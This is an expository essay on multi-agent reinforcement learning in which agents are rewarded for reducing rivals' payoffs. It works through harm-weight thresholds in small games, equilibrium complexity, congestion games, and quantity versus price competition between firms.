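# Training Agents to Profit and to Harm Rivals: Mixed Objectives in Multi-Agent Learning

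## What does it mean to reward an agent for harming its rivals?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, or agent, observes its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a number called the reward. Over many repetitions, it shifts towards actions that bring more reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at once in the same environment, which may be a game, an auction or a simulated market. Each agent's reward depends on what the others do.

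Designers usually set an agent's reward equal to its own score or profit, but a reward can be any number a programmer knows how to compute, including one that rises when another agent's profit falls. Researchers have trained agents on mixtures of these two rewards. Economists had already studied the same mixture in people and called it spite. Rewarding harm might let one agent exploit another. It might also ruin every agent, including the harmful one, or lead to a rivalry that they all survive.

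### Several learners in one environment

An agent learns a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards discounted so that a point tomorrow counts for slightly less than a point today. When there are several agents, the usual formal setting is the Markov game. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) defines this as a set of states, a set of actions for each player, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and everyone's actions. The target is fixed for a single agent, but with several it changes as the others learn, so a policy that does well against today's rival may do badly against the same rival after another week of training. Theorists therefore look for an equilibrium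 instead of a best policy. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing its policy alone.

The base payoff is what the environment gives an agent, such as profit, points or apples collected. The effective reward is the number the agent is trained to maximise. In ordinary reinforcement learning they are the same. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, take the distinction from interdependence theory, a school of social psychology which holds that people respond to an "effective matrix" of outcomes as they value them, rather than the "given matrix" in the rules of the game. The idea that people transform payoffs this way is a hypothesis about their motives, whereas the designer of a trained agent writes the transformation in code.

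### The harm weight

With two agents, the effective reward of agent 1 is

U₁ = r₁ − s · r₂

where r₁ and r₂ are the base payoffs and s is the harm weight. The weight works as an exchange rate: the agent will give up as much as s units of its own payoff to take one unit from its rival. Suppose one action leaves the agent with 10 and the rival with 10, while another leaves them with 8 and 2. At s = 0 the agent prefers the first. At s = 0.5 the two actions are worth 5 and 7, and it prefers the second. The switch comes at s = 0.25, since the agent is paying 2 to destroy 8.

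With more than two players, the rivals' average takes the place of the single rival:

Uᵢ = rᵢ − s · (average base payoff of the others)

Using the average keeps s comparable between small and large groups. In the two games that McKee and colleagues used, each of five players can fire a beam that takes 1 from their own reward and 50 from that of whoever it hits. One hit lowers the average reward of the other four by 12.5, so ignoring retaliation and later effects, the shot is worth firing when s is above 0.08.

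An agent at s = 0 is self-interested and indifferent to its rivals' payoffs. At s = 1 it is a relative-payoff agent, which maximises the gap between its own payoff and its rival's. As s grows without bound, the agent's own payoff stops mattering and it becomes a pure suppressor, whose only reward is −r₂. A pure suppressor would prefer getting 0 while its rival gets 1 to either of the outcomes in the example above. Any agent with s above 1 will sometimes make trades that leave it further behind its rival. At s = 3, for example, it will give up 2 of its own payoff to reduce its rival's by 1.

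The formula is much older than machine learning. Milchtaich (2012), in *Comparative statics of altruism and spite*, traces the weight to Edgeworth (1881), who called it a "coefficient of effective sympathy". The modern linear model of altruism and spite comes from Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, though Levine credits the simplest version to earlier authors. Levine wanted to explain ultimatum bargaining, in which one player demands a share of $10 and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A self-interested second player would accept any demand below $10, but real players often refuse large ones. A player facing a demand of $7 gets 3 − 7s by accepting and 0 by refusing, so they refuse only if s is above 3/7, or about 0.43. Under this model, rejection rates can therefore be used to estimate how spiteful the population is.

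But the people making the demands come from the same population, and the plain model failed to predict what they demanded. Players as spiteful as the rejections implied should have demanded considerably more. Levine therefore let the weight depend on the opponent, so that a player feels warmer towards someone who seems altruistic and colder towards someone who seems spiteful. The plain model's failure is a good reason to doubt that a fixed s describes people. It matters less for artificial agents, whose designers can fix s, but it does suggest that people won't treat a spiteful agent as they would treat a selfish one.

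### One quantity, many letters

Authors write the mixture in many ways and use the same letters for different quantities. We can convert between these forms by dividing the reward by a positive constant, which doesn't change the ranking of outcomes and therefore doesn't change the agent's best choices.

Work on altruism gives the weight the opposite sign. Villin and Dimitrakakis add λ times the other agents' average reward to an agent's own reward. *On Altruism and Spite in Bimatrix Games* (Fasoulakis, Bakopoulos and colleagues, 2025) adds λ times the opponent's payoff and defines spite as a negative λ. In both papers, s = −λ.

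Auction theorists tend to use weights that add up to one. In *Spiteful Bidding in Sealed-Bid Auctions*, Brandt, Sandholm and Shoham have bidders maximise such a combination of their own profit and their competitors' losses. *Spiteful Bidding in the Dollar Auction* gives the two-player version as (1 − α) times own profit minus α times the rival's. Dividing by 1 − α gives s = α/(1 − α). Morgan, Steiglitz and Reis (2003), in *The Spite Motive and Equilibrium Behavior in Auctions*, instead use α for s itself, so α = 0.5 means s = 0.5 in their model and s = 1 in the dollar-auction model. The number of bidders can also affect the conversion. *Non-Asymptotic Mean-Field Games* (2014) subtracts α times the sum of all rivals' payoffs, so with four bidders an α of only 0.25 corresponds to s = 1.

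Finally, in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making*, Wang, Ventre and Polukarov (2025) trained simulated traders, weighting an agent's own reward by ω and the rival's loss by 1 − ω.

| Source | Effective reward as written there | Harm weight s |
|---|---|---|
| Villin and Dimitrakakis | own + λ × others' average | −λ |
| Fasoulakis and colleagues | own + λ × rival's | −λ |
| Levine, two players, without the dependence on the opponent | own + a × rival's | −a |
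| Milchtaich, n players | own + r × sum of others' | −(n − 1)r |
| Morgan and colleagues, two bidders | own − α × rival's | α |
| *Spiteful Bidding in the Dollar Auction* | (1 − α) × own − α × rival's | α/(1 − α) |
| *Non-Asymptotic Mean-Field Games*, n players | (1 − α) × own − α × sum of others' | (n − 1)α/(1 − α) |
| Wang and colleagues, at a fixed ω | ω × own − (1 − ω) × rival's | (1 − ω)/ω |

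Some models have no equivalent s. Social value orientation (SVO) is a measure from psychology, written as an angle, of how someone weighs their own payoff against other people's. If an agent weights its own payoff by cos θ and the other's by sin θ, then s = −tan θ, and −45° gives the relative-payoff agent. McKee and colleagues instead use the angle as a target for the ratio between the others' average reward and the agent's own, and they reduce the agent's reward for missing it. An agent with a target of 0° therefore loses reward when it and the others are all earning, so it isn't quite self-interested.

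*Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents* (Aradhye, Lagziel and Solan, 2025) treats spite as a tie-breaker. Its agents maximise their own payoff first, and choose an option that hurts someone else only when it is tied for best for themselves. This is roughly equivalent to giving harm an infinitesimal weight in their objective. These agents would never sacrifice any of their own payoff to harm others, although Milchtaich treats that sacrifice as the mark of spite.

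### When two agents become perfect enemies

Add up the effective rewards of two agents with the same harm weight:

(r₁ − s · r₂) + (r₂ − s · r₁) = (1 − s)(r₁ + r₂)

At s = 1, the two agents are playing a zero-sum game, whatever the base game. Villin and Dimitrakakis point out that the same holds for any number of agents if they all have s = 1 against their rivals' average. On the traders' scale, s = 1 is ω = 0.5. An agent at that value counts a rival's loss as heavily as its own gain, although Wang and colleagues describe it as a neutral starting point.

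A game between two agents is zero-sum, up to a rescaling of rewards, when their harm weights multiply to 1, because each agent's effective reward is then a negative multiple of the other's. A weight of 2 against a weight of 0.5 meets this condition. The limiting case is a pure suppressor (ω = 0) facing a self-interested agent. Wang and colleagues correctly call their pure suppressor zero-sum because it faces such an opponent, so one agent's reward is r and the other's is −r. Two pure suppressors are not in a zero-sum game, since their effective rewards sum to −(r₁ + r₂), and both prefer a market in which neither earns anything to one in which both earn 10.

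Zero-sum games are also easier to solve. Fasoulakis and colleagues note that when both players have s = 1, linear programming finds an equilibrium efficiently. They prove that for weights strictly between −1 and 1, finding an equilibrium is in general as hard as it is for two self-interested players.

### Which games respond to the weight

In some games a harm weight changes nothing. Take first a constant-sum game, in which the base payoffs always add up to the same total c, as when two players divide a fixed pot or play Go for a win or a loss. Since r₂ = c − r₁,

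U₁ = r₁ − s(c − r₁) = (1 + s) · r₁ − s · c

The harm weight s multiplies the agent's own payoff by a positive number and subtracts a constant, because whatever the agent gains, its rival loses. The best reply to any given opponent is therefore the same for every s of zero or more. Larger rewards can still affect how fast or how smoothly some algorithms learn, but not what is optimal.

At the other extreme is the common-payoff game, in which both players always receive the same amount r, as partners do in the cooperative card game Hanabi. Here

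U₁ = r − s · r = (1 − s) · r

For any s below 1, the agent's reward is a positive multiple of r, so it plays exactly as a selfless partner would. At s = 1, its reward is zero whatever it does. Above 1, the multiple is negative, so the agent tries to minimize r even though r is also its own payoff.

Most situations of interest lie between these extremes. Schelling called them mixed-motive games, meaning that players' interests partly conflict and partly coincide: two shops compete for customers, but both do better if the street isn't full of litter. Fasoulakis and colleagues give a decomposition that covers all the cases at once. In terms of s it reads

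U₁ = (1 + s) · (r₁ − r₂)/2 + (1 − s) · (r₁ + r₂)/2

The first term represents the contest over who gets more, and the second represents the shared interest in increasing the total. A self-interested agent gives them equal weight. At s = 0.5 the contest counts three times as much as the shared interest, and at s = 1 the shared interest has no weight. If the base game has only one of the two parts, changing the balance between them makes no difference, or none until s reaches 1. So a moderate harm weight can change behaviour only in a mixed-motive game, and even there it has no effect if the most profitable action is already the most harmful.

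An experimenter who adds a harm term to a board game and sees no change has therefore learned little about harm terms. The same is true of a team task at s = 0.5.

### Spite, profit, punishment and envy

Spite means valuing a rival's loss for its own sake, though several other motives can produce the same act. Suppose a fishing boat can cut a rival's net, which makes the boat lose 1 and the rival lose 4. If the boat's weight s on the rival's loss is above 0.25, it cuts the net whenever it can, even on the last day of the season.

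A self-interested boat may also cut the net if the fish that escape will be worth more than 1 to it later, but it won't on the last day of the season.

In markets, harm done for profit is hard to tell from spite. Morgan and colleagues suggest that their bidders may envy a rival's surplus or may have calculated that a poorer rival will compete less well afterwards, and Brandt and colleagues offer the same two explanations. Aradhye and colleagues open with Israel's 5G spectrum auction of August 2020, in which one group of companies, Cellcom, paid 30% more than another, Pelephone, for an inferior bundle of frequencies. Cellcom's chief executive wrote that "we chose not to hurt the others, and they chose to hurt us". That may be true, but the bidders also compete for telephone customers, and a bidder that drains a competitor's cash to weaken it in next year's market could be entirely self-interested.

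The difference matters to a designer. A positive s can stand in for future gains that a short simulation leaves out, but the trained agent will still give up its own profit to harm rivals in settings where doing so brings no later gains.

Punishment depends on what the rival has done. A punishing boat cuts the net of a rival that fished in the closed season and spares one that kept the rules, while a boat with a fixed s doesn't distinguish between them.

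Some punishment is harm for profit, since it deters the next offence. Fehr and Fischbacher, in *Why social preferences matter*, distinguish this from reciprocity, in which people retaliate against a hostile act even when they can expect no material gain. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, make the same distinction but count vengefulness as a form of spite, because the avenger values the harm itself. They separate it from "generalized spite", which doesn't depend on provocation. A constant s models only generalized spite.

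The effect of inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal outcomes, depends on who is ahead. An inequity-averse agent running a fishing boat may cut the net of a rival with a much larger catch. If its own catch is larger, it leaves the rival's net alone and may hand over some fish.

The standard model dates from 1999 and comes from Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*. For two players with payoffs x₁ and x₂ it is

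U₁ = x₁ − α · max(x₂ − x₁, 0) − β · max(x₁ − x₂, 0)

where α measures the dislike of being behind and β the dislike of being ahead, with β no larger than α and always between 0 and 1. (This α is not the auction theorists' α.) While the player is behind, the formula reduces to (1 + α)x₁ − αx₂, which is a harm weight of s = α/(1 + α). With α = 4, the player acts as if s = 0.8 and will give up a dollar to cost the opponent $1.25. Once the player is ahead, the formula becomes (1 − β)x₁ + βx₂, or s = −β/(1 − β), and the player is an altruist. At β = 0.5 it doesn't mind whether it keeps a dollar or gives it away.

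So an inequity-averse player looks spiteful only when it is behind, and its s stays below 1 however large α becomes. Fehr and Schmidt believe that some people also enjoy being ahead, which corresponds to a negative β, but they leave these people out because they think they have almost no effect on equilibrium behaviour in the experiments they consider. Leaving them out would matter much more in an environment where an agent can widen its lead at little loss to itself.

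### Exploitation and coexistence

Effective reward is a poor measure of how well an agent has done. Two relative-payoff agents that each earn 10 have effective rewards of zero, and so do two that have bankrupted each other. The outcomes to watch for therefore have to be defined in terms of base payoffs.

Exploitation is an outcome in which one agent earns more than it would if both agents were self-interested, while the other earns less. Suppose two self-interested agents would earn 10 each. If training one of them to harm the other changes the payoffs to 12 and 5, that is exploitation. If the payoffs change to 8 and 2, it is not, because the harmful agent earns more than its rival but less than the 10 it would have earned without that training. It would still score well on any measure of relative performance, so its payoff has to be compared with what it would earn in the self-interested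 pair, not with the victim's payoff.

Stable coexistence is an outcome in which every agent keeps a positive base payoff, and which persists after all the agents have adapted to each other. The second condition is harder to meet, because an agent can exploit a victim indefinitely if the victim has stopped learning, but a victim that is still learning may retaliate or leave the market. Stable coexistence can be unfair, so if two agents' payoffs stay at 12 and 5 after both train further, the outcome counts as both exploitation and stable coexistence.

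## How large must the harm weight be before behaviour changes?

A harm weight changes an agent's behaviour only when it is large enough for the extra harm to the rival to outweigh the agent's lost earnings. In games with two players and two actions each, we can calculate this threshold by hand.

### Three small games

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player cooperates or defects. Two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each, while a defector facing a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Player 1's effective reward, r₁ − s · r₂, is then:

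| Player 1's action | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 − 2s | −3s |
| Defect | 3 | 1 − s |

Defecting beats cooperating by 1 + 2s in both columns. At s = 0 it already dominates, meaning that it is the better action whatever the rival does, and a positive s only widens the margin. Two players with any positive harm weight therefore defect and earn 1 each, just as two self-interested players do. Only strong altruism, with s below −1/2, could change the result.

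The stag hunt is a game about trust between two hunters. They get 4 each if both hunt the stag and 2 each if both hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 3.

| Player 1's action | Rival hunts stag | Rival hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 4 − 4s | −3s |
| Hunt hare | 3 | 2 − 2s |

For self-interested hunters, both hunting stags and both hunting hares are equilibria. With harm weight s, hunting stags together is worth 4 − 4s to a hunter, and switching to hares is worth 3, so the stag equilibrium disappears above s = 1/4. Above that threshold, a hunter will give up 1 to reduce a stag-hunting partner's payoff by 4, and hunting hares dominates. Even if only one hunter is this spiteful, a self-interested partner who anticipates it will hunt hares too. Both then earn 2 instead of 4, so the spiteful hunter is not exploiting its partner.

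In chicken, two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, they get 3 each. If one dares and the other swerves, the one who dares gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both dare, they crash and get 0 each.

| Player 1's action | Rival swerves | Rival dares |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 3 − 3s | 1 − 4s |
| Dare | 4 − s | 0 |

Daring is the better reply to a driver who swerves, whatever the harm weight s ≥ 0. Against a driver who dares, a self-interested player swerves and gets a payoff of 1. A player with s above 1/4 would rather crash, giving up that 1 to reduce the other driver's payoff by 4, so daring is its dominant strategy. A self-interested rival that knows this will swerve, so the spiteful player earns 4 and the rival earns 1.

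Whether that counts as exploitation depends on what two self-interested drivers would have earned. Their game has three equilibria. In two of them, one driver always dares and the other always swerves. In the third, each swerves half the time and earns 2 on average. The spiteful driver has exploited its rival relative to the third equilibrium, since it has doubled its own payoff and halved its rival's, but it has gained nothing relative to the one in which it already dared. The weight helps by determining which driver swerves. If both drivers have a weight above 1/4, however, both dare and each earns 0.

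### What sets the threshold

The threshold in these games is the payoff an agent gives up by switching actions, divided by the payoff its rival loses. The stag hunt and chicken share a threshold of 1/4 only because I chose payoffs that make the trade 1 for 4 in both. If a lone hare hunter got 3.8 instead of 3, deserting the stag would lower its payoff by only 0.2, and the threshold would fall to 0.05. If it got 2, the threshold would be 0.5. So no value of s is mild in general. A designer who sees no change at 0.1 and 0.2 in the original stag hunt cannot conclude that 0.3 is safe.

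Even below the threshold, raising the harm weight s increases how likely the partner must be to hunt stag before doing so is worthwhile. The required probability is (2 + s)/(3 − 3s), which is 67% for a self-interested hunter, 78% at s = 0.1, 92% at s = 0.2 and 100% at s = 0.25. If two agents start training with a habit of hunting stag 80% of the time, hunting stag gives each a higher expected reward at s = 0.1, and the habit strengthens. At s = 0.2, hunting hare gives the higher expected reward, so they drift towards both hunting hare, even though both hunting stag is still an equilibrium and a better one. The effective threshold for learning agents can therefore depend on how they behave at the start of training.

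The same probability gives the stag hunt a third equilibrium, in which both hunters randomise so that neither action is better than the other. As s rises from 0 to 0.2, the hunters in this equilibrium go for the stag more often, and their average base payoff rises from 2.67 to 3.60. But the equilibrium is unstable, because if either hunter becomes slightly more or less likely to hunt stag, the other's best reply moves the same way and the pair does not return to it. Milchtaich proved that when players share a common weight, more altruism, or less spite, can lower their payoffs only at unstable equilibria.

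Agents with more actions have more thresholds, and each may be small. In models of market competition, a firm that can adjust its output by a single unit may respond to almost any positive s.

### Computing an equilibrium

With hundreds of actions per player, nobody can find an equilibrium by inspecting a table. The difficulty for a computer also depends on s. When both players have the same s, the game combines a zero-sum contest with a common-payoff game. At s = 1 only the zero-sum contest remains, and it is easy to solve. For s strictly between −1 and 1, Fasoulakis and colleagues proved that finding an exact equilibrium is PPAD-complete.

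PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution always exists but may be hard to find. Solving one is like starting at one end of a line on an enormous railway map and looking for the other end, when every station has at most one track in and one track out. The other end must exist, but the line may pass through more stations than any computer could visit. Finding an equilibrium is a problem of this kind, since Nash proved that every finite game has one. A PPAD-complete problem is as hard as any in the class, so a method that always solved it in a reasonable time, meaning one that grows only polynomially with the number of actions, would solve all the others too.

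The proof disguises an ordinary game as a spiteful one. Take any two-player game with payoffs a₁ and a₂. Build a new game whose base payoffs are a₁ + s · a₂ for player 1 and a₂ + s · a₁ for player 2, and give both players harm weight s. Player 1's effective reward is

(a₁ + s · a₂) − s(a₂ + s · a₁) = (1 − s²) · a₁

and player 2's is the same multiple of a₂. For s between 0 and 1 that multiple is positive, so the spiteful players in the new game behave exactly like self-interested players in the old one. A fast method for spiteful players would therefore work for self-interested players as well, and earlier research had shown their problem to be PPAD-complete. At s = 1 the multiple is zero and the disguise fails. The theorem concerns the hardest games, so it is no obstacle to solving an easy one like chicken at s = 0.3.

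An approximate equilibrium can be easier to find. A player's regret is the most it could gain by changing its strategy alone, and an exact equilibrium is one where nobody has any. If base payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and both players have the same s between 0 and 1, Fasoulakis and colleagues can efficiently find strategies with regret of at most 1 − s. They solve the game as though s were 1 and keep the answer. This works because

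r₁ − s · r₂ = (r₁ − r₂) + (1 − s) · r₂

A player can't improve the first part by deviating, because the strategies are an equilibrium of the relative-payoff game. Deviating can't raise the second part by more than 1 − s, because r₂ is never above 1, so the player's regret is at most 1 − s. This bound is useful at s = 0.9, where it is 0.1, but nearly worthless at s = 0.25, where it is 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. The best efficient method for games in general guarantees regret of at most about 1/3, so this method gives a better guarantee only when s is above about 2/3.

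### Easy to solve, bad to play

An equilibrium that a computer finds quickly under strong spite may still be a bad one for the players. At s = 1 the three games above become the same game. A player's effective reward is 3 for defecting, hunting hare or daring against a rival that does the opposite, −3 if the roles are reversed, and 0 if both do the same. In the unique equilibrium, both players take the aggressive action and get an effective reward of 0. Their base payoffs are 1 each in the prisoner's dilemma, 2 each in the stag hunt and 0 each in chicken, but this difference doesn't change the reward of relative-payoff agents.

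Fasoulakis and colleagues show that when both players are altruistic, weighing each other's payoff positively (s between −1 and 0), the outcome with the highest total payoff is an approximate equilibrium, with regret of at most 1 + s. Their method for spiteful players does not give this guarantee about total payoff.

Regret can also be low when the outcome is poor. One of the test games is a coordination problem in which both players get 10 if they match on either of two actions, 2 if they match on a third, and −100 for the worst mismatch. Gradient descent, which improves the strategies in many small steps, found near-equilibria for most combinations of weights. But matching on the third action is also an exact equilibrium, so we can't tell from a near-zero regret whether the players earned 10 or 2.

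In another experiment, the algorithm adjusted the players' weights as well as their strategies. It started with self-interested players and regret of about 0.34, and reduced the regret to a low value. The paper takes results like this as a sign that altruism or spite can lead to more stable solutions. I think that is true in a limited sense. Changing players' preferences until they are content with their strategies removes the incentive to deviate, but it may not improve their base payoffs.

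Learning agents may not reach an equilibrium even when it is quick to compute. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Linear programming finds the equilibrium, which is to play each side half the time. Two agents that keep shifting towards the action with the higher current payoff will circle that point, and under simple gradient learning with a fixed step size they spiral away from it. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, Fasoulakis and colleagues tested 441 combinations of weights and reached excellent approximations for all of them. Defecting gains a player 1 + 2s whatever the rival does, so each player can find its best action without predicting the other's. This holds even at weights for which the general problem is PPAD-complete.

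### Crowds of drivers

Theorists who study larger populations often model traffic, where every driver slows the others. The standard model has so many drivers that each one has a negligible effect on the average delay. A weight on that average would do nothing, so s applies instead to the total delay that a driver causes everyone else. A driver with s = 0.5 will accept an extra minute on the road to delay the others by a total of two minutes.

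Suppose drivers choose between a wide road that always takes 30 minutes and a narrow one that takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers on it. Self-interested drivers split evenly, and both roads take 30 minutes. Because these drivers are indifferent between the roads, any positive harm weight s moves some of them to the narrow road, where they delay others. At s = 0.25, two thirds of drivers take the narrow road and the average journey lasts about 37 minutes. At s = 0.5, all of them take it and every journey lasts an hour, twice as long as when drivers are self-interested.

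The worst that this can do has a limit, at least while s is below 1. The price of anarchy is the total delay in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total delay that a central planner could achieve. Chen and Kempe (2008), in *Altruism, selfishness, and spite in traffic routing*, proved that if delays rise linearly with traffic and all drivers share one weight, it is at most

4/(3 − 2s − s²)

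This gives a bound of 1.33 for self-interested drivers, 1.64 at s = 0.25, 2.29 at s = 0.5 and over 10 at s = 0.9. The two-road example reaches the bound at s = 0.5, since a planner could cut the average to 26.25 minutes by sending only a quarter of the drivers to the narrow road. Fully altruistic drivers, at s = −1, would choose that split on their own.

In *Internalization of Social Cost in Congestion Games*, Milchtaich (2021) proved that when everyone has the same harm weight, lowering it never raises the total cost in two broad settings. The first has a vast number of drivers, each a negligible share of the traffic, who range from selfish to altruistic and face suitably rising congestion costs. The second has a few large players, such as haulage firms, that can divide their traffic between routes whose costs rise linearly, and there the result also covers spite. In one example, three firms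 around a ring can each send traffic a short way or a long way, and s is the weight each places on its rivals' average. When s is at or below −2/3, the firms use only the short way and the total cost is 9. Self-interested firms (s = 0) send 90% of their traffic the short way, and the cost is 9.69. At s = 1 the share falls to 79% and the cost rises to 10.64.

The result doesn't extend to games in which a few players must each commit to a single route. *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2014) shows that, when delays in these games are linear, the price of anarchy rises from 2.5 with selfish players to 3 with fully altruistic ones. An altruist may stay in a bad arrangement because moving would hurt somebody else, so more bad arrangements count as equilibria. Chen and colleagues also warn that many results about altruism don't carry over to spite,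 so we can't reverse the sign and expect the opposite effect.

Populations with mixed weights are harder to predict. Chen and Kempe proved that an equilibrium still exists, even with infinitely many types of driver. If all drivers choose among the same set of parallel roads and place a positive average weight β (that is, −s) on other people's delay, the price of anarchy is at most 1/β. For example, if half the drivers are fully altruistic and half are selfish, total delay is at most twice the minimum possible. Without altruists, the price of anarchy has no upper bound if delays can rise steeply enough.

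But that bound requires everyone to have access to every road. *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020) drops this requirement and compares mixed populations of altruistic and selfish drivers with entirely selfish ones. Altruists can do the most harm when they make up exactly half of the traffic. With linear delays, total delay can then be 1.5 times what it would be if everyone were selfish, and this ratio can reach 3 if delay can rise with the fourth power of traffic. By comparison, entirely selfish traffic with linear delays can have at most 1.33 times the optimal total delay.

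Three roads are enough to produce the effect, as in an example from *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Hill and Brown, 2024). The top road always takes two hours, the bottom road always takes one, and the middle road takes one hour for every thousand cars on it. A thousand drivers can use any road, and another thousand can use only the top and middle roads. If all the drivers are selfish, the restricted drivers take the middle road, the others take the bottom road, and everyone arrives in an hour.

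If the restricted drivers become fully altruistic, each counts an hour of their own time on the middle road plus an hour of delay to others. That equals the two hours they would spend on the top road, so they may all move there to make room. The selfish drivers then fill the middle road, which still takes an hour, and the bottom road is empty. Nobody gains, and total delay rises from 2,000 hours to 3,000.

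Hill and Brown also found conditions under which altruists never make things worse. The network must be one that can be built by joining roads end to end or side by side, every driver must have access to every route, and no combination of connecting roads may be closed to through traffic. The three-road example fails the second condition. The outcome there also depends on whether the weight altruists give to other people's delay passes a threshold. If they counted it at 90% of their own, their weighted delay on the middle road would be 1.9 hours instead of 2. They would stay on that road, and total delay would remain at 2,000 hours.

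## Can an agent earn more by being trained to hurt its rival?

An agent trained to hurt its rival can earn more if the rival responds to aggression by backing down. The driver in chicken gained this way when there were only two actions. The same happens between firms that choose how much to produce, but the effect reverses when they choose prices.

### Two firms that choose quantities

Two firms sell an identical product and choose their outputs, q₁ and q₂, at the same time. The margin on each unit, meaning price minus cost, is 12 − q₁ − q₂. Firm 1's base payoff is its profit:

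r₁ = q₁(12 − q₁ − q₂)

An extra unit earns the margin but also lowers the margin on everything firm 1 already sells, so its profit changes at a rate of 12 − 2q₁ − q₂. Setting this rate to zero gives a self-interested firm's best reply, q₁ = 6 − q₂/2. The firm cuts its output by one unit for every two its rival adds. Two self-interested firms therefore produce 4 units each, since 4 = 6 − 4/2. The margin is then 4, so each firm earns 16.

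Now suppose firm 1 hands the decision to an agent with harm weight s. Each extra unit it produces costs firm 2 an amount q₂, which the agent counts as a gain of s · q₂. Its best reply becomes

q₁ = 6 − (1 − s) · q₂/2

At s = 1 the last term disappears and the agent produces 6 whatever its rival does. A self-interested rival does best by producing 3. The margin falls to 3, so the agent earns 18 and the rival earns 9. This is exploitation, because two self-interested agents would have earned 16 each.

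The agent's whole gain comes from the rival cutting its output. If the rival had kept producing 4, the agent would have reduced its own profit from 16 to 12 by raising its output from 4 to 6. Because the rival cuts its output to 3, the agent earns 18 instead.

A self-interested agent that started at 6, with its rival at 3, would cut back to its best reply of 4.5, which would earn 20.25 if the rival didn't react. But the rival would expand again, and the two would end up back at 4 each. The harm term works as a commitment because it removes the agent's reason to cut back. Economists call the 6-and-3 result the Stackelberg outcome, after a model in which one firm chooses its output first and the other sees it before choosing.

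Increasing the agent's incentive to harm its rival raises its own profit only up to a point. Against a self-interested rival, the agent produces 12(1 + s)/(3 + s) and the rival produces 12/(3 + s). The agent's profit peaks at s = 1. At s = 3 its profit is back to 16, although the rival's has fallen to 4. As the agent approaches a pure suppressor, its output approaches 12 and both firms' profits approach zero.

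### When both designers add a harm term

If both agents have s = 1, each produces 6, and the margin and both profits are zero. The table shows the designers' profits when each can choose among three weights, with designer 1's profit listed first in each cell.

| Designer 1's weight | Designer 2 picks 0 | Designer 2 picks 1/3 | Designer 2 picks 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16, 16 | 12.96, 17.28 | 9, 18 |
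| 1/3 | 17.28, 12.96 | 13.5, 13.5 | 8, 12 |
| 1 | 18, 9 | 12, 8 | 0, 0 |

If the designers can choose only a weight of 0 or 1/3, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Choosing 1/3 earns a designer more whatever the other does, but when both choose it they earn 13.5 instead of 16. If they can choose only 0 or 1, they are playing chicken.

To find the equilibrium when any weight is allowed, note that designer 1 cares only about true profit and uses s₁ as a way to pick an output. Given the other agent's weight s₂, that agent will produce 6 − (1 − s₂) · q₁/2. Substituting this into firm 1's profit gives

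r₁ = q₁ · (6 − (1 + s₂) · q₁/2)

which is highest at q₁ = 6/(1 + s₂). The weight that makes agent 1 produce this amount is

s₁ = (1 − s₂)/(1 + 3s₂)

If both designers choose the same weight, then s(1 + 3s) = 1 − s, and the only positive solution is s = 1/3. Each agent then produces 4.5, the margin is 3 and each firm earns 13.5. Neither designer can gain by changing only its own weight, but both would earn more if neither used a weight.

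The formula also allows unequal equilibria. The best response to s = 0 is s = 1, and vice versa, so a designer who commits to s = 1 first can keep the profit of 18. In all of these equilibria, total output is 9 and combined profit is 27, compared with 32 for two self-interested agents. The unequal equilibria require identical products. If customers see even a slight difference, only the equal equilibrium remains.

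### Two firms that choose prices

Now let two firms with no costs sell similar but not identical products and compete by setting prices. Firm 1 sells 12 − 2p₁ + p₂ units, so it loses two customers for each unit it adds to its own price and gains one for each unit its rival adds. Its profit is

r₁ = p₁(12 − 2p₁ + p₂)

A self-interested firm's best reply is p₁ = 3 + p₂/4. Two such firms charge 4, sell 8 units and earn 32 each.

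With a harm weight s, the agent's best reply is p₁ = 3 + (1 − s) · p₂/4. At s = 1 the agent always charges 3, and a self-interested rival charges 3.75. The agent sells 9.75 units and earns 29.25, while the rival sells 7.5 and earns about 28.1. The agent earns more than its rival but less than the 32 it would have made without the harm term. Cutting its price from 4 to 3 would have lost it 2 even if the rival had stayed at 4, and the rival's price cut loses it another 0.75. If both agents have s = 1, both charge 3 and earn 27.

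The designers in this market earn more by training their agents to be kind. If designer 1 faces a self-interested rival, its most profitable weight is about s = −0.26, which leads its agent to charge 4.29. The rival raises its price to 4.07, and the firms earn 32.14 and 33.15. The kind agent earns slightly more than a self-interested one would, but its rival gains more. When both designers choose their weights, the equilibrium is s = −1/3, with prices of 4.5 and profits of 33.75 each. Customers pay more, as prices move closer to the 6 that a cartel would charge.

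So the effect of a harm term depends on how the rival responds to aggression. Economists call actions strategic substitutes if aggression by one side makes the other less aggressive, as with quantities here. They call them strategic complements if it makes the other more aggressive, as with prices.

### Owners who distort their managers' incentives

Economists worked this out in the 1980s for company owners and the managers they hire, under the name strategic delegation. *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) models owners who care only about profit but may pay a manager on a mixture of profit and sales revenue. The owners set the contracts first, and the managers then see each other's contracts and compete. Both owners reward sales when the firms compete on quantity, and discourage sales when the firms compete on price. Sklivas published a similar model in the same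 year.

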